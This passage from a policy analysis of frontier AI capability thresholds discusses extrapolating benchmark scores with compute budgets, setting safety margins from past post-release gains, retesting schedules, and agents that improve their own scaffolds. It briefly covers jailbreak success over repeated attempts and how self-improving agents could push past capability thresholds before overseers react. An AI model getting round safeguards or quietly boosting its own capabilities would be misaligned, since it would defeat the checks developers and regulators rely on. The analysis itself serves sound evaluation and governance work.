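| 24 | 61 | 70 |
| 240 | 75 | 84 |
| 2,400 | 83 | 90 |
| 24,000 | 88 | 94 |

A regulator could read the curve in the other direction to find how much computing each model needs to reach the threshold. By the formula, Gemini 3.0 reaches the 75th percentile with about 250 GPU-hours and Gemini 3.1 with about 50. This *crossing budget* is more informative than a pass or fail because it shows who has enough computing to reach the threshold, and that the newer model needs about a fifth as much.

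OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers a precedent from safety testing. It reports the model's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get around its refusals, as a function of how many attempts the attacker gets. The model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the attacker's success rate is pass@k with k = n.

The objection is that the interesting part of the curve usually lies beyond the data. The largest AIRA2 budget was 576 GPU-hours, so the last two rows of the table are extrapolations. The formula also approaches 100 by design, so every model will cross any threshold below 100 if the curve is extended far enough, and such a crossing is not evidence about the model.

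Small errors in the predicted score also change the crossing budget a lot, because the curve is nearly flat where it meets the line. The formula's predictions for held-back results were typically off by 3.6 percentile points, and an error of that size in either direction would put Gemini 3.0's crossing budget anywhere from about 120 to 590 GPU-hours. The measured scores suggest that the crossing came later than the formula predicts, since the score with eight GPUs was still 71.8 after 192 GPU-hours.

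A rule could still use the proposal, but these problems limit how. An evaluator could extrapolate no more than tenfold, hold back the result at the largest tested budget to check the prediction, and use the upper end of the error range instead of the central estimate. The rule might require stronger safeguards for a model if the upper estimate reaches the capability threshold within a stated budget. A new scaffold would still need a new curve, because the old one only applies to more of the same search.

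### The effect on research speed

Benchmarks matter because they may predict how fast AI research will go. A threshold could be set on that speed directly, as part of Anthropic's is and as OpenAI's measure of progress per generation is. It would then apply equally whether the speedup came from the model's weights, a better scaffold or a thousand parallel agents. This removes the problem in the AIRA2 example, because more search would count to the extent that it speeds up research. It also avoids treating a high Kaggle score as dangerous when it has no effect on anyone's work.

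Under its framework, OpenAI can confirm that a model has crossed the threshold only after the faster pace of progress has lasted for several months. The framework gives the example of a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, sped up to take four weeks. Three months at that pace would produce about three new generations of models before OpenAI could be sure that the first had crossed the threshold.

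Measurements of research speed also combine AI's effect with the effects of staff, computing and ideas that would have come anyway. Anthropic revised its threshold in July partly for this reason. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic argues that such a trend could well continue without accelerating. Counting the threshold as crossed would also be reasonable, because an AI system powerful enough to offset a large slowdown would be a warning sign even if the overall trend looked normal.

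The wording affects the dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had earlier denied a doubling attributable to AI, which suggests that AI's contribution alone must reach a factor of two. The policy's requirement is weaker, since the overall rate must double but automation need only be plausibly responsible for a substantial part. METR's estimate of a factor of about two, with AI accounting for perhaps 80% of the increase, comes close to meeting that requirement but is too uncertain to settle the matter. Mowshowitz has a stronger case under the policy's wording than under Anthropic's summary of its measurements.

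The amount of work AI agents do is easier to count than the progress it produces. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports OpenAI's figure that its agents do three days of work for each day its human researchers do. If all that work were equally useful, the company would have four times as much research labour as its human researchers provide alone. Progress could still rise much less, and Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researcher productivity need not double progress.

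Developers can best deal with the delay by using early and late indicators together. OpenAI pairs its measure of past progress with a test for a superhuman research agent, and Anthropic's threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration. Anthropic also suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. Randomised trials such as METR's pilot could supply such a threshold, since they can give a result within weeks of a model becoming available. They would cover only a few tasks, but a developer could run them before giving the model to all its staff.

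### Setting a margin from past gains

A safety margin should cover what people are likely to add to a model after it is tested. The EU Code asks signatories to account for improvements after the assessment and for elicitation that was too weak, but gives no method. Before 2026, Anthropic stated its margin in words. A previous version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model with existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

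Past models offer a way to put a number on this:

1. Record each earlier model's score in the test before release.
2. Find the best score anyone later reached with the same weights, within a stated period and budget.
3. Convert both scores to log-odds, ln(P / (100 − P)), and subtract the first from the second.
4. Choose a margin m that covers most of these gains, and lower the threshold by m on the same scale.

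Suppose an earlier model had gained as much as Gemini 3.0 did from its score of 56.8 with AIRA2 on one GPU. MLEvolve, a scaffold that came out later, scored 64.1 with Gemini 3.0 and one GPU. AIRA2 itself reached 76.0 with more computing. The two gains give very different margins for a threshold of 75:

| Later gain used for the margin | Gain in log-odds | Score at which safeguards start |
|---|---|---|
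| Another scaffold, one GPU | 0.31 | 69 |
| Same scaffold, eight GPUs for 72 hours | 0.88 | 55 |

A new model that scored 57 before release would pass with the first margin but need safeguards with the second. A margin based only on better scaffolds would miss the gains available to someone who spends more on computing. If the gains from better scaffolds and more computing added up, the margin would need to be even wider, though the two gains may partly overlap.

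Evaluators also need a separate margin for sampling error. If they want to be 95% confident that a model is below 75 when tested, and the standard error is 3.5 points, the score must be under about 69. AIRA2's 71.8 with eight GPUs for 24 hours would be too high even without a margin for future gains. OpenAI applied a similar principle to hacking ability in August, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It tightened its controls before the system card confirmed in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

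The main weakness is the small number of past cases. If the gains of earlier models and the next one come from the same distribution, the chance that the next gain exceeds the largest of n earlier gains is 1/(n + 1). That chance is 10% with nine past models and 5% with 19. A developer has perhaps that many models in total, and the older ones are weak evidence of how current models respond to scaffolds. Pooling results from several companies would help. Records of post-release gains are also biased because people try hardest to improve popular models, so other models may lack known gains only because nobody looked for them.

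A margin in training compute, such as Anthropic's original sixfold buffer, would avoid benchmark scores, but converting a scaffold's effect into compute-equivalent gain is even less reliable. When Anthropic dropped its buffer, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right size confidently. That is a fair reason to revise a margin often but a weaker reason to have no number, since without one nobody can check afterwards whether the margin was large enough.

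Wide margins have drawbacks because crossing a threshold can halt development. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's policy similarly committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Developers are more likely to accept a wide margin if entering it triggers less disruptive measures, such as closer monitoring and a fuller test, and development halts only at the threshold itself.

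### When to retest, and who should do it

A developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin. If people improve results with a given model by r log-odds a month, a margin of m lasts about m/r months. With a margin of 0.88 and gains of 0.1 a month, the developer would have to retest within nine months, or sooner if gains come in jumps.

Frequent tests can become superficial, though. Anthropic originally ran comprehensive assessments every three months, then switched to running them after six months' worth of post-training improvements because its teams had been prioritizing frequency over quality. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the EU Code, signatories update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A short automated test each month and a thorough one twice a year would be a sensible compromise.

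Some events should bring the date forward, such as a much better public scaffold, a large fall in prices, new tools or a release of the weights. Present rules cover such events unevenly. OpenAI's framework covers new agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only its own staff use them, and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model. Twenty-six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Anthropic's rules, as written, require an extra analysis when it deploys a more capable *model*, but not when an old model gets a much better scaffold, although the next Risk Report would cover that model too.

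Developers are well placed to run the tests because they have the weights, versions without refusals, and plenty of computing power. They also have a reason to stop looking for improvements once a model has passed. Outsiders have fewer resources, but thousands of them build scaffolds for public models, and one may find an improvement the developer missed. On MLE-bench-30, for example, Toledo and colleagues' agent scored higher with o3 than OpenAI's agent did with the newer GPT-5.

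It would make sense to let outsiders submit scaffolds and have an independent evaluator run them. The developer would provide lasting access to the model and pay for the compute, and the evaluator would keep the test tasks secret. Small rewards for scaffolds that beat the current best could work much like the bounties companies pay for reports of security flaws. When the scaffolds bring out dangerous abilities, the evaluator would have to keep the successful ones private, since publishing them would help the people the threshold is meant to guard against.

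Outside evaluators' current access to models is either short or meant for purposes other than retesting capabilities. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, while the EU Code gives 20 as an example of enough time for most evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes placing Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The same arrangement could also cover capability retests.

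Retesting an open-weight model can inform people, but the developer can't withdraw the weights or add monitoring to copies it doesn't control. The margin at release therefore has to last as long as anyone might use the model. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for tests with fine-tuning if the weights will be public.

### Agents that improve their own scaffolds

People need weeks or months to write a better scaffold, which gives evaluators time to react, but an agent might do it overnight. Gideoni and colleagues have already used automated search to write scaffolds for mathematics questions, and a scaffold is the kind of software coding agents write every day. A model released with the ability to improve its own scaffold can produce some of its later gains itself.

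How far such gains go depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one harder. Suppose the first round adds a log-odds gain of G, and each later round adds a fraction q of the one before. If q is less than 1, the total approaches

G / (1 − q)

With G = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the total is 0.6, which would take a model from the 57th percentile to about the 71st. With q = 0.9, the total is 3.0, which would take it to the 96th. The first round is the same in both cases, so a test that allows only one round can't distinguish a model that will soon level off from one that will pass the threshold.

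Evaluators should therefore let the agent work on its own scaffold during the test, within a stated budget, and record the score after every round. Three or four rounds would give a rough idea of q. The agent should develop the scaffold on one set of tasks and face new tasks in the final test. Otherwise they could mistake luck for self-improvement, since the winning scaffolds in Gideoni and colleagues' experiment scored lower when retested.

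The ability to improve scaffolds should also be scored separately, because it is a form of AI research. OpenAI's definition of self-improvement explicitly includes a system that increases its own capability. If an agent substantially improves its own results with the weights fixed, that is evidence about whether it has reached the research threshold, even if its final benchmark score is below the cutoff. A margin based on what human scaffold writers can achieve would also be out of date.

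### The budgets of outsiders and developers

The right test budget depends on who might cause the harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the people in each setting can spend very different amounts.

An ordinary outside user has to rent everything. At $3 per GPU-hour, AIRA2's largest budget costs about $1,700 per contest plus tokens, which a small team could afford for one important task but not for thousands. The provider can also watch for misuse and cut off an account. But there are many outside users, and for some harms a single success is enough. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 gets through. A misuse test should therefore allow many attempts, each with a modest budget.

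Two kinds of outsider don't fit this description. A state that steals the weights may have computing power on the scale of an AI company's, and no provider would be monitoring its use. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations cover this case by including protection against users backed by leading states. Users of open-weight models also aren't bound by a provider's limits, though most still have little computing power.

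Testing for a developer's internal use requires a far larger budget. Anthropic and OpenAI both define their research thresholds by effects on their own researchers, who can run many copies of the newest model before anyone outside has it. If those researchers use 10,000 times as much computing as outsiders, as Wildeford loosely guessed, the equivalent of a 24 GPU-hour test would be 240,000 GPU-hours per contest, over 400 times the largest budget in the AIRA2 experiments. No evaluator will run such a test on 30 contests, and extrapolating that far from smaller budgets would be little better than guessing.

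The budget curve is a good basis for misuse thresholds because the relevant budgets lie within or near the range that evaluators can test. For internal use, the developer is already running the large experiment in its daily work, so it can measure how much faster its research goes and use benchmark curves mainly as an early warning. A model might reasonably fall below the threshold for public release with limited budgets but above the threshold for internal use, in which case safeguards would have to begin before release.
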